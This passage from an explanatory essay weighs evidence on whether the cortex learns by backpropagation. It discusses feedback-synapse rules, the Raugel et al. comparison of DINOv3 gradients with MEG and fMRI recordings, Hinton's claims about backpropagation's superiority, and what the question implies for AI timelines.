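UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* presents this as a contrast with artificial networks and quotes Komiyama saying that the finding fundamentally changes our understanding of credit assignment. The contrast is real, but several models of backprop-like learning also give feedback synapses their own learning rule, such as the anti-Hebbian rule in deep feedback control.

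The detailed results are harder to reconcile with some of these models. In the Kolen–Pollack method, a feedback synapse changes in proportion to the forward activity of the layer it returns to. If one neuron carried both signals, with the feedback synapse on its apical dendrite, blocking the neuron's spikes should disrupt learning at that synapse. Wright and colleagues found no such disruption. This objection doesn't apply to the original Kolen–Pollack circuit, which puts feedback synapses on separate cells. It is also weakened by the fact that apical dendrites receive local input that may have nothing to do with errors.

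Strengthening at the basal synapses that depends on the cell's own spikes looks Hebbian. It would also fit models in which feedback makes a neuron fire more when it should be more active, because the spikes would already reflect the error. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how each neuron affects the movement, as in the experiment where mice controlled a picture.

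### Why resemblance can't identify the learning rule

The best-known similarity between the cortex and networks trained by backpropagation is in how they respond to images. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at naming objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The order of processing matches too. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compared human brain responses with the layers of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. Deeper layers best matched later brain responses, with a correlation of 0.96.

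These comparisons concern only the forward pass. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, asked whether the backward pass also has a counterpart in the brain. They used two existing sets of recordings from people looking at photographs:

- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs. Four people saw 22,500 images.
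- Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and shows where activity occurs. Eight people each saw 10,000 images.

The researchers gave the same kind of images to DINOv3 and recorded the activity on the forward pass and the gradients on the backward pass at each of its 12 layers. They fitted linear formulas to predict the brain recordings from the activity and from the gradients separately, and tested them on images not used for fitting. They repeated the comparison with seven other models, including some trained on labeled images and some trained on images with captions.

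In all eight models, the gradients predicted brain activity better than chance. They even improved on predictions from forward activity alone, mostly in later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But their order was wrong for backpropagation:

| | Forward activity | Gradients, if the brain ran backpropagation | Gradients, as found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Early layers match early areas | Early layers match early areas | A weak trend the other way |
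| Time | Early layers peak first | Late layers peak first, after the forward pass | All layers peak together, along with the last forward layer |

The correlation between a layer's depth and the distance of its best-matching brain areas from the primary visual cortex was 0.35 for forward activity and −0.27 for gradients. The second correlation is only just significant (p = 0.04), so the evidence that gradients lack the expected order is stronger than the evidence that they reverse it. Raugel and colleagues conclude that deep networks and the brain probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms.

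The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. DINOv3's gradients depend on its training objective, which is to match the output of a slowly changing copy of the model. If the brain used backpropagation to predict the next moment or plan a movement, the same photograph would produce quite different errors. The gradients are also calculated from the image, so they may predict brain activity just because they contain information about what is in the picture. That could explain why all the layers peak together.

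The MEG data may also be too coarse in time to show errors travelling backward. The researchers reduced the data to 30 samples per second, or one every 33 milliseconds, so errors that crossed one stage every 10 milliseconds would pass through ten stages in about three samples. The order of the forward pass was visible in the same data, so a slow backward sweep should have been visible too, but a fast or weak one might not be. Theories such as O'Reilly's don't involve a separate backward sweep. Raugel and colleagues also note that neither method can detect learning at individual synapses or separate the layers of the cortex.

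The study is evidence against the idea that the brain runs an explicit backward pass with an objective like DINOv3's. It is also one of the few attempts to look for a backward pass in the brain.

Similarity in the forward pass isn't good evidence for backpropagation either, because different learning rules can produce the same responses. With small steps, backpropagation takes the two-synapse network to about w1 = 0.93 and w2 = 2.15. Feedback alignment, in the earlier example, took it to w1 = −1.5 and w2 = −1.33. If the input varied, the hidden activity would be 0.93 times the input in the first network and −1.5 times the input in the second. A linear formula that predicts a recorded neuron from the hidden activity can rescale either one, so both networks would predict the neuron equally well.

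These comparisons can test the objective and the architecture, but if every model learns by gradient descent, they can't test whether the brain does too. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that the best model of mouse visual cortex learned by a self-supervised method, which compares images without using labels. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was unrelated to how well it predicted the mouse's neurons, although the two are correlated in primates. This suggests that a mouse's visual system has a more general purpose than naming objects.

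### Whether backpropagation is the better algorithm

In 2023 Hinton began to argue that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. For decades, most people who doubted that the brain uses backpropagation had assumed that the brain had something better. Hinton pointed out that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models then had perhaps a trillion, yet a model like GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any one person.

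Hinton's second argument was that thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. No two brains have the same wiring, so people can't do this. They have to explain things in sentences, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits.

One reply to the first argument is that the model was trained on far more text than any person could read. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per weight. A child who has heard 100 million words has about a million synapses for each word. Backpropagation is very good at storing a huge amount of data in relatively few connections, whereas the brain has many connections and must learn from little experience. There was no selection pressure for the brain to memorise text on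 the scale of the internet.

Hinton has argued that people's advantage in learning from little data is partly an illusion. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples, and a person who does the same also relies on years of earlier learning. This is a fair point about new tasks, but it doesn't explain why a child needs far fewer words than a language model for that earlier learning.

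The ability of artificial neural networks to share what they learn depends more on digital hardware than on backpropagation. Identical copies of a network could also exchange weight changes if they learned by predictive coding or even a Hebbian rule. Brains couldn't exchange changes this way even if they ran perfect backpropagation, because one brain has no synapses that match another's.

O'Reilly takes the same success as a reason to think that the cortex approximates backpropagation. Raugel and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the brain's efficiency with data and energy points to a different and perhaps more efficient strategy. All three arguments infer the brain's algorithm from how well a whole system performs. Since data, architecture, hardware and evolution also affect performance, none of the arguments is strong on its own. Much of the brain's ability might come from evolution,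 which would let it manage with a weaker learning rule, and this possibility weakens O'Reilly's argument the most.

Forecasters have also argued about what the question implies for AI timelines, meaning how soon AI might match human abilities. In the late 2010s, one line of reasoning went roughly like this:

- If the brain uses backpropagation, evolution and engineers found the same solution. No major idea is missing, and human-level AI could come soon.
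- If evolution could have produced backpropagation but settled on something else, the alternative is probably better, and AI may have to wait until someone discovers it.
- If living tissue can't run backpropagation at all, evolution never had the choice, and the brain's method reveals little about which is better.

One objection was that the important question is whether the brain follows gradients, not how it computes them. Backpropagation computes gradients efficiently on a computer, but a physical system with many parts working in parallel might have other ways to compute them. Another objection was that artificial networks wouldn't necessarily match the brain's abilities even if they shared its learning rule. The brain might also depend on innate knowledge, a special architecture or a better long-term memory, and each could take years to reproduce.

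The second case also assumes that only the brain's algorithm, or a better one, can reach human-level performance. Progress since then has made that assumption look doubtful. Language models trained by backpropagation have become capable across a wide range of tasks, while the question of how the cortex learns is still open. Engineers made up for whatever the models lacked by using more data and computing power than an animal can get. If the cortex does use another rule, the practical lesson may be more about how little computing power or how few examples a machine needs to learn than about how capable it can become.
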